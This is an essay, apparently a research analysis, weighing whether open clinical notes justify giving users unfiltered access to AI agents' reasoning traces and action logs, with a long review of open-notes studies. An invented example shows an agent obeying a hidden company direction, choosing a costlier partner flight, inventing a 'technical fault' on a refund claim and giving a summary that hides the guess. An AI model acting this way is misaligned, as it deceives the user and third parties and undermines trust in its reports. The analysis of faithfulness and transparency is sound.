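# Open Medical Notes as a Precedent for Giving Users Access to AI Reasoning and Logs

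## What open notes are, and the argument drawn from them

Open notes is the practice of routinely letting patients read their clinical notes online. A clinical note records a clinician's findings from a visit, an assessment of what they mean, and a plan. For most of the twentieth century, patients rarely saw these notes. *Open notes in psychotherapy*, a survey of Swiss psychotherapy students, reports that health institutions in around 30 countries have since begun to offer online access to medical records, including notes. In the United States, federal rules require such access.

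A similar question now arises about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user by taking actions such as sending messages, making purchases or changing files. An agent leaves records of its work, often including pages of text in which the underlying model works through the problem. The company that runs the agent decides how much of this the user can see. Doctors once had the same control over their notes, and many expected trouble if patients could read them. If little of that trouble occurred, that seems like a reason to open AI records too.

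### The note and its intended readers

A note usually contains the clinician's impression of the patient, the examination findings, the patient's medical, surgical and social history, and the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), according to *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes*. The paper adds that members of a care team use the note to communicate with each other.

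Much of the modern format for medical notes comes from Lawrence Weed, a professor at Yale in the 1950s who thought his residents' notes were chaotic. In *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, Wise (2024) describes how Weed pressed for a fixed template, now called the SOAP note: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the clinician observes and measures), Assessment, and Plan. Weed wanted writers to go "through the labor of organizing" their thoughts, so the assessment was supposed to show their reasoning as well as their conclusion.

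The expected readers of medical notes were other professionals. In Harvard Gazette's *Knowing what the doctor knows* (2022), Tom Delbanco, a Harvard physician who later co-founded OpenNotes, said the record used to be "basically mine". It helped him remember the patient and inform colleagues, and it let insurers check the billing. Wise finds no mention of patients as readers in Weed's writings, but Weed did come to support the idea. In *Larry Weed, 1975* (2017), the patient advocate e-Patient Dave quotes him as saying that "the patient must have a copy of his own record".

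### From a proposal to a legal duty

Two years before that remark, the pediatrician Budd Shenkin and the social scientist David Warner had proposed the same thing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wanted patients to routinely receive a "complete and unexpurgated copy of all medical records, both inpatient and outpatient" (quoted in Woods, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013, *Patient Experiences With Full Electronic Access to Health Records and Clinical Notes*). They thought this would help with four things: the quality of care, relations between doctors and patients, continuity when patients moved between doctors, and excessive bureaucracy. In *Open Notes in the Context of Humanistic Medicine*, Shenkin (2025) writes that the most important aims are for patients to understand their own case and for openness to lead to a frank, trusting relationship with their doctor. Shenkin also concedes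 that the idea only became practical with electronic records.

A few doctors went ahead on paper. *Primary Care Patient Records in the United Kingdom* mentions a Birmingham practice that opened its full records to patients in 1977 and a London one that followed in 1983. Delbanco dates his own change of mind to a visit shortly after the 1973 article. A printer had come to him with uncontrolled blood pressure, trouble at home and at work, and an admitted couple of beers a day. Delbanco suspected more. Since printers can read upside down, he told the man that he was struggling over whether to write "alcohol abuse" in the chart. After about half a minute of silence the man replied that he had better write it down. By Delbanco's account this changed the man's care and his life, and Delbanco began sharing records with patients. (It is one anecdote, told decades later by an advocate.)

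Patients without such a doctor generally had to sue to see their records until Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA, in 1996, Alabama Public Radio (2014) reported. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, lets individuals "inspect and obtain a copy" of the health information about them in a "designated record set", which roughly covers the records that providers and insurers use to make decisions about a person. Providers had 30 to 60 days to respond and states could set the price of copies, a contributor to KevinMD (2010) complained, and few people requested their records.

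In about 2000, hospitals began to offer patient portals, secure websites where patients could see their medication lists and some test results and email their care team. Most portals left out clinicians' notes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs was an early exception. Woods and colleagues describe its pilot, which enrolled 7,464 patients at nine facilities between 2000 and 2010 and let them read everything from specialists' notes to discharge summaries.

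The experiment that gave the movement its name began in 2010, after Delbanco and Jan Walker, a nurse and researcher, persuaded the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation to pay for it. According to OpenNotes' own timeline, 105 primary care doctors invited 20,000 of their patients to read the doctors' notes online at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Geisinger Health System in rural Pennsylvania and Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. Many doctors had resisted the idea, fearing that patients would be frightened or ask too many questions, and that doctors would write less openly about sensitive matters. The results were good enough that several health systems made plans to adopt the practice, and more than 50 million patients in the United States and Canada had access before any law required it.

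The legal requirement to share notes comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The federal government released the rule implementing the Act in March 2020 (Jeffcoat, *The 21st Century Cures Act Final Rule*, 2021), and it took effect on April 5, 2021. The rule forbids "information blocking", meaning practices that restrict patients' access to their electronic health data. At first, the duty to share covered eight types of clinical note, free of charge, including consultation notes, discharge summaries and progress notes (ECRI, *Rule against Information Blocking Took Effect April 5, 2021*, 2021). Since October 2022 it has covered all electronic health information in the designated record set (OpenNotes, *ONC Federal Rule*). Patients already had a right under HIPAA to request their records, but they had to wait for them, and the newer rule makes prompt electronic access the norm. That access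 is still a little short of "complete and unexpurgated", because ONC, the federal office that wrote the rule, lists eight exceptions, and the rule does not cover psychotherapy notes.

Some countries gave patients online access earlier. Estonia and Finland introduced it nationally in 2010, according to *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*. One region of Sweden began in 2012, and by January 2025 more than 8 million people in the country had opened their record at least once, Moll, Rexhepi and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Perspectives on Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records in Sweden*. In England, family doctors' practices must now give patients over 16 access to new entries in their records. More than nine million people viewed their records through the NHS app in October 2023, according to NHS England's *Millions more people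 given access to their GP records online* (2023).

### The records an AI agent leaves

An AI agent's work leaves several texts, which differ in who or what produces them, and no single one corresponds to the medical note. The following case is invented.

An airline has cancelled Joan Pettifer's Friday flight from Oslo to Vienna. She asks a travel company's AI agent to handle the problem and lets it use her email and a payment card.

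The instructions set the agent its task. Some come from the user and some, usually, from the company. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) would have the agent's operating environment store them at the start of every task, together with the agent's permissions and settings. In Joan's case they include these lines:

> Joan's request: Get me to Vienna by noon on Saturday for no more than €250, and claim the refund for the cancelled flight.
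>
> The travel company's standing directions: Prefer partner airlines if their fare is within 10 percent of the cheapest. Do not mention these directions.

The action log is the surrounding software's record of the tools the agent called, the data it sent and received, and the time and result of each action.

```
09:02:11  read_email      search "cancelled"
          -> 1 message, received Tuesday
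09:02:38  search_flights  Oslo-Vienna, arrive by Sat 12:00
          -> 9 results; cheapest: EUR 198, direct, arrives 10:50
09:03:20  book_flight     partner airline, EUR 212, one stop
          -> confirmed; arrives 11:20
09:04:05  submit_claim    refund EUR 176, cause: "technical fault"
          -> accepted for review
```

The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer or action.

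> The email came on Tuesday and she is only asking now, so she probably doesn't read her mail closely. I'll keep the message short. The one-stop flight leaves earlier, which allows more time for delays, so I'll book it. The refund form requires a cause for the cancellation, but the email doesn't give one. Technical fault is common, so I'll put that.

The reasoning summary is a shorter text made from the reasoning trace and shown in its place.

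> I compared flights that arrive before noon, chose one with time to spare, and filed your refund claim using the airline's cancellation email.

With the log, Joan could find out that a cheaper direct flight would have got her to Vienna half an hour sooner. She could also see that the claim cited a technical fault, but she would need the trace to learn that this was a guess. The summary doesn't mention the guess, so a reader would naturally assume the cause came from the airline. The company's directions suggest a commercial reason for the odd choice of flight, but the trace gives a different one, and the four records don't show which is right.

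Logs and reasoning traces have different origins, though policy documents often treat them as one thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, calls on developers to build logging that captures tool calls and their results along with reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Ordinary software writes the log as the agent calls its tools, while the model itself generates the trace. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) stresses that the trace is the same sort of text as the answer, and that the model has learned to write it first, in a scratchpad. Software detects a marker at the start of the scratchpad and sends the text that follows to a separate channel. Where a company keeps the trace private, Ronacher presumes that a simpler model redacts and condenses it for display.

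The log covers some of the same ground as the findings and plan in a clinical note. The assessment is harder to place. A clinician composes it after thinking, for colleagues to read, and leaves most of the thinking out. Its form is closest to the reasoning summary, except that the person who did the thinking also writes the note. The raw trace has no real equivalent in a medical chart. The closest thing is perhaps Delbanco wondering aloud in front of the printer whether to write "alcohol abuse", though the chart would contain only the phrase and not his deliberation.

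### The argument in six premises

The case for opening AI records on the strength of the medical precedent runs like this:

1. Reading their notes helped patients and did little harm.
2. A user stands to an AI agent much as a patient stands to a clinician.
3. The AI record is a true account of the work, as a note is.
4. Users can make good use of it.
5. Having readers does not spoil it.
6. No reason for withholding outweighs these.

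Therefore users should have unfiltered access to the reasoning traces and action logs of the agents that act for them. Unfiltered means the whole record as it was made, without summary, redaction or delay.

The first premise is about medicine, and the second applies it to AI. That step works only if the two situations share whatever produced the benefit. Delbanco gives more than one explanation for the benefit. He says patients forget about half of what happens in a visit, and the note reminds them which test to schedule and which medicine they agreed to take. Patients also find mistakes in their notes. Joan has little to remember, since the agent has already done the work, but she does have something to check. If patients benefited mainly from the reminders, open notes are a weaker precedent for her case than they seem.

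Joan's position also differs from a patient's. A clinician owes the patient duties that the profession enforces, while Joan's agent works under directions from a company with its own interest in the booking. This weakens the analogy, but it may well strengthen the case for access, because Joan has more reason to look at the agent's reasoning and logs.

Whether the trace and the summary are true accounts depends on their faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. The trace mentions slack in the timetable, but if the direction about partner airlines actually caused the booking, the trace is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. The log is simpler to check, since an entry either matches the booking or doesn't. The summary inherits any fault in the trace and can add its own.

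Good use, in the fourth premise, has to mean more than reading. The aim is calibrated trust, where users accept a system's work when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Anyone could find the €198 fare in a log of four entries, but an agent that works for hours leaves a much longer one, and Ronacher remarks that the traces some models reveal can be long and confusing.

Open access can also affect candour, the writer's readiness to record doubts, suspicions and unflattering judgments. A doctor who expects the patient to read the note may leave out the suspicion about drink. A model has no embarrassment to avoid, but a company does, and if it disliked the line about Joan's mail habits, it could train its model to stop generating such lines. That training might also remove the admission that the agent guessed at the cause of the cancellation. A log of tool calls doesn't depend on candour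 in this way, though someone still decides which events it covers.

The sixth premise has to address every reason a company might give for withholding records, such as trade secrets, security, and the privacy of other people whose data the agent touched. The travel company would also rather not show that it quietly favours its partners, but for a much worse reason.

All six premises have to hold for each type of record separately, so the argument could succeed for action logs and fail for traces. If it fails, users may still have a claim to the records. Delbanco gives "it's the right thing to do" as one rationale for open notes, alongside the evidence of benefit. Someone who thinks the same about giving users access to agents' records doesn't need the first premise or a medical precedent.

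### Who has argued for something like it

Hardly anyone has argued this analogy in full. The six premises reconstruct a case that various writers have made in parts, mostly without mentioning medicine.

*The Patterns That Every AI/ML Platform Missed*, published in the Journal of AHIMA (American Health Information Management Association), makes the plainest appeal to open notes as a precedent. Writing in or around 2022, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano discusses clinical decision support, software that processes a patient's data and gives the clinician summaries or recommendations. One example is a tool from the records company Epic that would draw on the records of more than 140 million patients to suggest what had worked for similar people. Patients typically did not know that such outputs existed. Cordovano asks that they be able to obtain the outputs and correct errors in them, "in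 the same way that OpenNotes has transformed patient care". The legal argument is that HIPAA's right of access already covers information used to make decisions about an individual. The practical argument rests on examples such as a cancer patient who seeks a second opinion and needs to know whether the new doctor uses the same software as the old one.

This is a real but modest extension of the precedent from human writing to machine output. Cordovano wants the outputs and suggests that a clinical note could summarise them, but the article includes no demand for the software's reasoning or logs. The patient is also not the software's user, since the software advises the doctor about the patient.

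Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a newsletter essay from 2025, focuses on AI reasoning rather than medicine. It discusses the practice of showing users a summary instead of the reasoning trace, and argues that people who rely on a model for legal work, software or medical advice need some way to examine how it reached a conclusion. It also says that no tools exist for judging how well a summary matches the trace. The essay expressly does not call for every company to show everything to everyone. It proposes that businesses using AI in critical applications get full traces, that safety researchers get enough data to test whether traces predict bad behaviour, and that regulators get decision processes they can audit. It is unclear what access a private customer like Joan would have.

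The argument for action logs is fuller and more demanding. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that if individuals have a right to the data others hold about them, they should equally have a right to a complete record of what AI agents did on their behalf, and should be able to prove that nobody has altered it. Zhang built a small trusted program that sits between the agent and the user's computer. Every action passes through the program, which records it in a log where entries can be added but not deleted. The program combines the entries mathematically into a single short code, which would change if any past entry were changed. A user can prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 with 448 bytes of data. The system handles around 400 actions a second, which is ample for one person's agent, so speed is a poor reason not to keep such a log.

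The right Zhang describes applies only to agents running on the user's own hardware, where no company controls the log, and covers their actions but not their reasoning. Zhang also admits a gap that bears on the third premise. When an agent acts outside the trusted program, the log contains the agent's own report of the result, and nothing checks whether that report is accurate. Zhang draws an analogy with data protection law and does not mention medicine.

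*Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (Zohny, 2025) compares clinicians' reasoning with that of AI, but does not call for access to AI reasoning. Zohny discusses AMIE, a Google research system for medical consultations that lays out its reasoning step by step and cites clinical guidelines. Because clinicians work partly by intuition and often cannot explain their own judgments, Zohny considers AMIE's account more open than theirs in some ways. Zohny then withdraws much of this claim, because some of the visible reasoning may be justification after the fact, and the citations, which a reader can look up, may deserve more weight than the displayed reasoning. OpenNotes, the organisation best placed to argue for such access, has opened a lab on AI, but the lab's stated interest is in how AI can improve care and the patient-clinician relationship.

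Evidence that users want AI reasoning and logs is easier to find than arguments that cite open notes as a precedent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9 percent of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs from their agents. One interviewee had asked an agent to change a single project and found that it had changed others too. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that when Google stopped showing developers the raw reasoning of its Gemini model, users on its forum called the move a "massive regression". These people debug software for a living, so their wishes are weak evidence about what Joan would do with a trace.

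The Singapore Consensus comes nearest to making the idea general guidance. It tells developers to build interfaces that let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf, which would give Joan something like her log. It leaves open whether she would also see the trace. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that more logging is not always better, because detailed traces can expose users' data, workers' activity and companies' systems. It would limit each record to a purpose and a role, but open it to anyone who needs to question an action, including people who have no account with the provider and never used the agent. By that standard, the airline clerk who receives Joan's claim, with its invented technical fault, might have as good a reason as Joan to see part of the record.

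## What studies of open notes found

The first premise is that reading their notes helped patients and did little harm. Most of the evidence is what readers said they thought of the experience. Many of the best-known figures come from two surveys in the same three American health systems, and the results depend a good deal on who took part.

### The pilot and the survey that followed it

The pilot in Boston, Pennsylvania and Seattle ran for about a year and had no control group. Patients were supposed to get an email whenever their doctor signed a note, and could then read the note on the hospital's portal. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors’ Notes* (Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, 2012) reported the results. Of the 13,564 patients who had a note to read, 11,155 (82 percent) opened at least one. (The journal first printed 90 percent and later corrected a miscount at Geisinger, the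 Pennsylvania site.) The researchers then sent questionnaires to patients and doctors, and 5,219 of the patients who had opened a note answered.

The 105 primary care doctors all volunteered. Of 261 eligible doctors, 143 declined, including 118 of the 145 at Geisinger. Those who declined had expected more trouble. At Geisinger, 84 percent of the decliners surveyed thought they would spend more time on patients' questions between visits, compared with 45 percent of the volunteers. Doctors in Boston and Pennsylvania could also keep particular patients out of the study, and they excluded 297. Harborview enrolled 277 patients and left out 1,023, mostly because of major mental illness or substance abuse. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about some of the patients doctors worried about most.

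By 2014 all three systems had opened the notes of nearly all their outpatient clinicians, including surgeons, therapists and nurses. In 2017 researchers invited 136,815 portal users to take a new survey, and 22 percent responded. Walker, Leveille and colleagues (2019), in *OpenNotes After 7 Years*, analysed the answers of 22,947 people who had read at least one note. Because nearly all clinicians' notes were open, this survey largely avoids the objection about volunteer doctors, although individual clinicians could still opt out or block a note. The objection about volunteer patients is stronger than before, because most of those invited did not respond and fewer than half of outpatients at each site had a portal account.

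*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of mistakes in notes, uses the same 2017 survey as Walker and colleagues. It adds new questions but no new patients, so its agreement with their findings isn't independent confirmation.

### Engagement

In these studies, engagement means how involved patients feel in their own care. The pilot's questionnaire asked patients whether they agreed with statements such as "I am better prepared for visits". It covered six benefits: understanding one's conditions, remembering the care plan, preparing for visits, feeling in control, looking after oneself and taking medicines properly. At the three sites, 77 to 87 percent of readers agreed or somewhat agreed that they felt more in control.

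The 2017 survey used a stricter threshold. Patients rated the importance of notes from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted only scores of 8 or more as "very important". Notes were very important to 73 percent of patients for taking care of their health, 70 percent for feeling in control and 66 percent for remembering the plan. The lowest figure was 50 percent, for preparing for visits.

These numbers are high, but the questions made it easy to answer favorably. Delbanco and colleagues concede that patients may have endorsed positive statements partly out of confirmation bias. Doctors who answered similar questions about their patients were roughly half as likely as patients to see a benefit. That might mean patients overstated the benefit, but the doctors weren't well placed to judge. Many answered "don't know", and only 19 percent of readers in the pilot had told their doctor that they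 had read a note.

A harder problem is that patients had to judge what the notes caused without knowing how they would have felt otherwise. In the 2017 survey, 81 percent of people who had read four or more notes called them very important for taking care of their health, compared with 55 percent of those who had read one. Reading more notes may do people more good, but it is at least as likely that people who find notes useful go on to read more of them.

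### Trust

Neither survey reports trust among the benefits for patients. In the pilot, the evidence on trust came mainly from doctors. When asked for the best thing about open notes, 73 doctors responded, and their most frequent comments included stronger, more trusting relationships with some patients. Others wrote that the change had made no difference to their working lives.

Other studies relied on patients' own reports of trust. A 2025 systematic review, *Impact of online patient access to clinical notes on quality of care*, covered 19 studies, seven of which reported stronger trust between patients and clinicians. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* summarises earlier work in which patients felt better about their clinician after reading the notes and had a stronger sense of working as a team.

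Reported trust differs from calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the clinician is. Some readers lost trust for what sound like good reasons. Bell and colleagues quote patients who found notes of examinations that, by their account, never took place. A few patients changed clinicians, especially after someone ignored their attempts to correct a mistake. If those patients were right, losing trust benefited them, even though it would count as a harm in a study that measures success by rising trust.

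*Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyses 1,655 comments that patients left in their own records, and gives a less favourable picture than the surveys. Almost a quarter of the comments contained complaints, including about rude treatment, delayed care and what patients took to be lies in the notes. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so this isn't the rate of distrust among readers in general, but it does show that some people are angry after reading their notes.

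Trust also affects who reads their notes. Some non-readers in the 2017 survey wrote that they didn't need to look because they trusted their clinicians. Comparing readers' trust with non-readers' would therefore be a poor way to measure how reading affects trust.

### Mistakes in the notes

Safety is the benefit that matters most for Joan, who has to check an agent's work. The 2017 survey asked readers whether they had ever found anything in their notes that they thought was a mistake, apart from spelling and typing errors. Of 22,889 readers, 4,830 (21 percent) said yes and another 13 percent weren't sure. Of those who said yes, 42 percent called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious. That is 9 percent of all readers, including the 2 percent who considered the mistake very serious.

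The 21 percent is a share of readers, not of notes. Most had been reading notes for at least a year, and half had read four or more, so the share of notes with errors could be much lower.

Bell and colleagues classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The most common concerned diagnoses (98), medical history (85), and medicines or allergies (50). In 23 cases the note seemed to contain another patient's information, and in 12 it mixed up left and right. One patient found that the dose for an infusion was wrong by a factor of ten. Another was advised to end a pregnancy because the gestational sac was said to measure 25 millimetres with no visible signs of an embryo, and then saw that the ultrasound report gave its size as 2.5.

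Nobody checked these reports against the records or against what happened to the patients, and Bell and colleagues accept that some may be disagreements rather than errors. The low response rate is less of a problem here than elsewhere. About 110,000 of the people invited had opened notes, so even if every reader who didn't respond had found nothing wrong, the 4,830 who reported a mistake would be around 4 percent of the readers invited.

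Smaller surveys outside these three systems give broadly similar results:

- In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 people who used an online record in the UK (18 percent) had noticed errors.
- In *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, the figure was 26 of 210 (12 percent).
- In *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, about a quarter of respondents described a serious error in their own words, and the share was nearly the same in mental health care (26 percent) as in physical health care (25 percent).

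The records and questions differed, so the spread isn't surprising. The comments study adds evidence of what people do rather than what they report in surveys. One comment began, "It's the left foot, not the right", and more than a third of the comments (590) pointed to an error, an omission or something the patient disputed.

Finding a mistake provides only part of the safety benefit, because someone then has to correct it. Some of Bell's respondents got a correction at once, including one whose note had wrongly ruled out a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of cancer. Others were told that the entry couldn't be changed or never got a reply, and one spent months seeking a correction. Five studies in the 2025 review reported more accurate notes. Bell and colleagues leave the question of whether the corrections prevented injuries to future research.

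### Worry and the doctors' time

In the pilot, between 1 and 8 percent of readers reported confusion, worry or offence, though many doctors had expected notes to upset people. In 2017, 3 percent were very confused by their notes and 5 percent were more worried after reading them. Worry increased for 9 percent of patients in fair or poor health, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Privacy concerns were more common. Between 26 and 36 percent had them in the pilot, and 11 percent were "very concerned" in 2017.

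At Geisinger, 42 percent of the participating doctors said that patients worried more because of their notes. Both this and the patients' seemingly contradictory answers could be accurate, because a doctor with hundreds of patients could say yes because of just one or two anxious ones.

The low response rate is a bigger problem here than it was for mistakes. Patients upset by a note may have stopped reading or ignored a survey about how useful notes are, and the pilot had already excluded many of the patients most likely to react badly. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* reports finding no case of harm or legal action resulting from shared notes, which is reassuring, though upset patients may not tell anyone.

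The findings on open notes are least reassuring in mental health. *Open Notes in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, describes records that mix observation with provisional hypotheses, judgments of risk and information from other people. Such passages probably resemble an AI's reasoning trace more than any other part of the medical record does. A good experience with a family doctor's note on blood pressure is weak evidence of how people would react to reading either mental health notes or an AI's reasoning.

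Doctors also worried that open notes would take up more of their time. Delbanco and colleagues asked the participating doctors before the pilot what they expected, and afterward what had happened. The table gives the percentage who answered yes before and after the pilot.

| Effect on the doctor | Boston | Pennsylvania | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits take significantly longer | 23, then 3 | 32, then 5 | 21, then 0 |
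| More time on questions outside visits | 49, then 8 | 45, then 0 | 34, then 0 |
| More time writing notes | 46, then 21 | 36, then 14 | 34, then 0 |

The second row makes the result look slightly better than it was. Between 32 and 42 percent of doctors at each site were not asked that question in the second survey, because they didn't know how many of their patients were reading their notes or thought none were. Message counts are better evidence because they don't rely on memory. The volume of messages from patients in Boston and Pennsylvania did not change significantly between the year before the pilot and the year of the pilot.

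The doctors had only limited exposure to open notes, however. Invited patients made up 31 percent of the Boston doctors' lists and 21 percent of the Pennsylvania doctors' lists, and each Seattle doctor had fewer than 20 patients in the study. Later results were similar, with no significant change in any of the four studies of efficiency in the 2025 review. But some doctors changed what they wrote, a possible drawback that counting minutes or messages would not reveal.

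Most doctors, but not all, favoured open notes. At the two sites where they could choose to stop after a year, none did. In the survey, however, between 17 and 26 percent of doctors at each site said they would rather not continue. *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, a later and larger survey, found that 74 percent of clinicians considered open notes a good idea. Among those who knew that patients were reading their notes, 61 percent would recommend the practice to colleagues elsewhere.

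### Who reads, and who gains

The pilot's 82 percent reading rate applies to patients who used the portal, took part and had a note to open. Of all the patients on the doctors' lists, about one in six in Boston and fewer than one in ten in Pennsylvania read a note, though many of the others had no visit that year. At Harborview, which serves many poor patients, only 47 percent of participants with a note opened one. Most were new to the portal, and many had no computer of their own.

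About half of the 763 non-readers who answered the 2017 survey had forgotten about their notes or didn't know they were there, even though they used the portal for other things. Another 10 percent didn't know they had a right to look, so most non-readers hadn't decided against reading. Only 7 percent thought it wouldn't be useful. Encouragement may help, since 60 percent of readers whose clinicians had encouraged them read four or more notes, compared with 46 percent of other readers. Skill with computers probably matters as well. Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026) reports that digital literacy was the main predictor of who looked at test results before hearing from a clinician.

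Among patients who read their notes, those with less schooling reported the most benefit. In the 2017 survey, 65 percent of readers with a high school education or less found notes very important for preparing for visits, compared with 46 percent of those with a master's or doctoral degree. The figures were 63 percent for Black patients and 50 percent for white patients. Both gaps remained after Walker and colleagues adjusted for age, health, the number of notes read and other factors. The 2025 review found the same pattern elsewhere, with benefits for minority patients in three studies and for less-educated patients in two.

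These findings rest on small and unusual groups. Only about 6 percent of the readers had no education beyond high school, and fewer than 600 were Black. The survey was in English, and 75 of the readers in Bell's analysis spoke mainly Spanish at home. All the readers had signed up for a portal, opened a note and answered a questionnaire, so they are hardly typical of people the health system serves badly. Black patients were almost twice as likely as white patients to be very concerned about privacy.

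The pattern reverses for mistakes. Only 12 percent of readers with a high school education or less had found one, compared with 26 percent of those with a master's or doctoral degree. Among people who worked in health care, 31 percent had found a mistake, compared with 19 percent of everyone else. Less-educated patients probably notice fewer of the errors in their notes, or feel less sure that what they noticed is wrong, since it seems unlikely that their notes contain half as many.

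So the patients who benefited most from using notes to remember and prepare were the least likely to use them as a check. The finding that disadvantaged patients gain most from open notes is therefore little reason to expect disadvantaged users to gain most from an agent's logs.

### Reviews and randomised trials

The 2025 review covers 19 studies with 203,152 participants in total. It sorts the evidence by the US Institute of Medicine's six aspects of good care.

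| Aspect of care | Studies | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-centredness | 16 | 11 reported more engagement, 7 stronger trust, 6 high satisfaction |
| Safety | 14 | 5 noted better note accuracy, 4 better use of medicines, 5 privacy concerns |
| Equity | 6 | 3 found benefits for minority patients, 2 for less-educated patients, 1 equitable outcomes |
| Efficiency | 4 | no significant change |
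| Effectiveness | 0 | |
| Timeliness | 0 | |

No study in the review measured effectiveness (whether patients' health improved) or timeliness (whether care came sooner). Counting studies also doesn't show how large or how certain each effect was, and the counts are easy to inflate. For example, NIHR ARC NWL, the English research programme behind the review, announced that 14 studies had documented safety gains, but the review's figure of 14 covers every study with a safety outcome, including the five that raised privacy concerns. A more cautious post by the reviewers, Imperial College London's *Does Online Access to Medical Records Help Patients*, says many questions about the benefits remain open.

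Unlike surveys, randomised trials can show what would have happened without access, because chance decides who gets it and eager readers don't all end up in one group. A 2021 Cochrane review, *Adult patient access to electronic health records*, found ten such trials with between 78 and 4,500 patients each. Compared with usual care, access seemed to make little or no difference to whether patients felt empowered (three trials, 601 patients) or satisfied (three trials, 903 patients). It may have slightly improved how well patients kept up with check-ups and monitoring. None of the trials properly measured anxiety or worry. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low throughout.

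This seems to conflict with the pilot, in which more than three quarters of readers felt more in control. One possible reason is that patients credit notes for feelings they would have had anyway. Another is that the trials tested access to records in general, which can mean lists of medicines and test results with no clinician's notes. Nine of the ten also combined access with extras such as messaging, education or reminders. Both reasons probably explain part of the difference.

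Neves, Freise and colleagues (2020) report more positive results in *Impact of providing patients access to electronic health records on quality*. They reviewed 20 randomised trials with 17,387 participants and pooled the results on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Access lowered HbA1c by about 0.3 percentage points, and by 0.4 in the trials with the least risk of bias. The result held up in their checks, but it can't be credited to open notes. One of the diabetes trials also sent glucose readings to patients' phones with instant feedback, and another added half a day of training and messages with a care manager. The review's descriptions explicitly mention clinicians' notes in only two of the 20 trials, one with 107 heart failure patients and one with 78 people with type 1 diabetes, and both of those also provided more than access to notes.

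Medication use is a useful test of self-report because several kinds of study have examined it. In the pilot, 60 to 78 percent of patients on medication said they took it better because of the notes, which Delbanco and colleagues thought was perhaps the most clinically important result. Bell and colleagues cite a 2015 study without random assignment that also linked shared notes to better use of medicines. But Neves and colleagues found gains in medication safety without any improvement in whether patients took their medicines as prescribed, and the two trials that Cochrane considered on this point had conflicting results. Patients may sincerely but wrongly believe that they take their pills more regularly. Few of the trials involved open notes, so they don't refute the pilot, but they are a good reason not to rely on its figure.

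Newer research may not settle the matter soon. Veeva's *Online access to clinical treatment notes for outpatients*, the registration of a German-language trial, describes two groups totaling 1,092 participants. The trial improves on most of the older ones by studying notes specifically, but it doesn't assign people to the groups at random.

### Which benefits are well supported

The strongest finding is that patients who read their notes want to keep reading them. Nearly 99 percent of the pilot's respondents wanted access to continue, and 89 percent of the non-readers who answered in 2017 also thought access was a good idea. Self-report suits this question because patients know best what they want, but response rates were low, so the true figures could be lower.

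Several surveys and comments in medical records also provide good evidence that a sizeable minority of readers spot what they take to be serious mistakes, and that some of these lead to corrections. The examples are hard to dismiss as misunderstandings. The evidence on doctors' workload is also decent, partly because it includes message counts.

The effect on engagement is harder to judge. Patients can accurately report feeling in control, but they can't tell how much of that feeling comes from the notes, and the trials give little support for a large effect. The evidence on trust has the same weakness, and it doesn't show whether the added trust was deserved. The evidence for better use of medicines comes mainly from patients' own impressions. The studies of open notes in the 2025 review didn't measure whether patients' health improved.

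Open notes plausibly did little harm to most patients who chose to read them, but this is much less certain for people with serious mental illness, whom the pilot largely excluded at one site. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the first premise, that most patients who read their notes valued them, some caught errors, and few reported distress.

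## Who is entitled to the record, and what counts as part of it

The second premise is that a user's relationship to an AI agent is much like a patient's relationship to a clinician. Whether this holds depends on why patients are allowed to read their notes. Judges and legislators have relied on three grounds: the note is about the patient, the clinician made it as part of serving the patient, and clinicians use it to make decisions about the patient.

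A patient can usually claim all three grounds for access, so it rarely matters which one supports the right. It matters for Joan because she can't clearly claim all three. The travel company's agent worked for her, but much of what it recorded is about flights, and it made decisions on her behalf rather than about her. If patients are entitled to their notes mainly because the notes are about them, Joan's claim needs a different basis.

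### Records made in a person's service

Margaret MacDonald, a patient in New Brunswick, stopped taking thyroid pills on the advice of a new doctor, Elizabeth McInerney. She began to worry about her earlier care and asked McInerney for her complete file. McInerney handed over everything she had written herself but withheld the reports from earlier doctors, which she regarded as their property.

New Brunswick had no statute on patients' access to their medical records, so the courts had to find another basis for the claim, and each found a different one. The trial judge compared the file to a portrait, which belongs to whoever paid the artist. The majority on appeal read a promise of access into the contract for treatment. In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the doctor owned the physical file and relied instead on fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty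 that the law imposes on some people entrusted with another's interests. It held that a patient may inspect and copy everything the doctor considered in giving advice or treatment, including other doctors' reports, and that a doctor who refuses access must justify the refusal.

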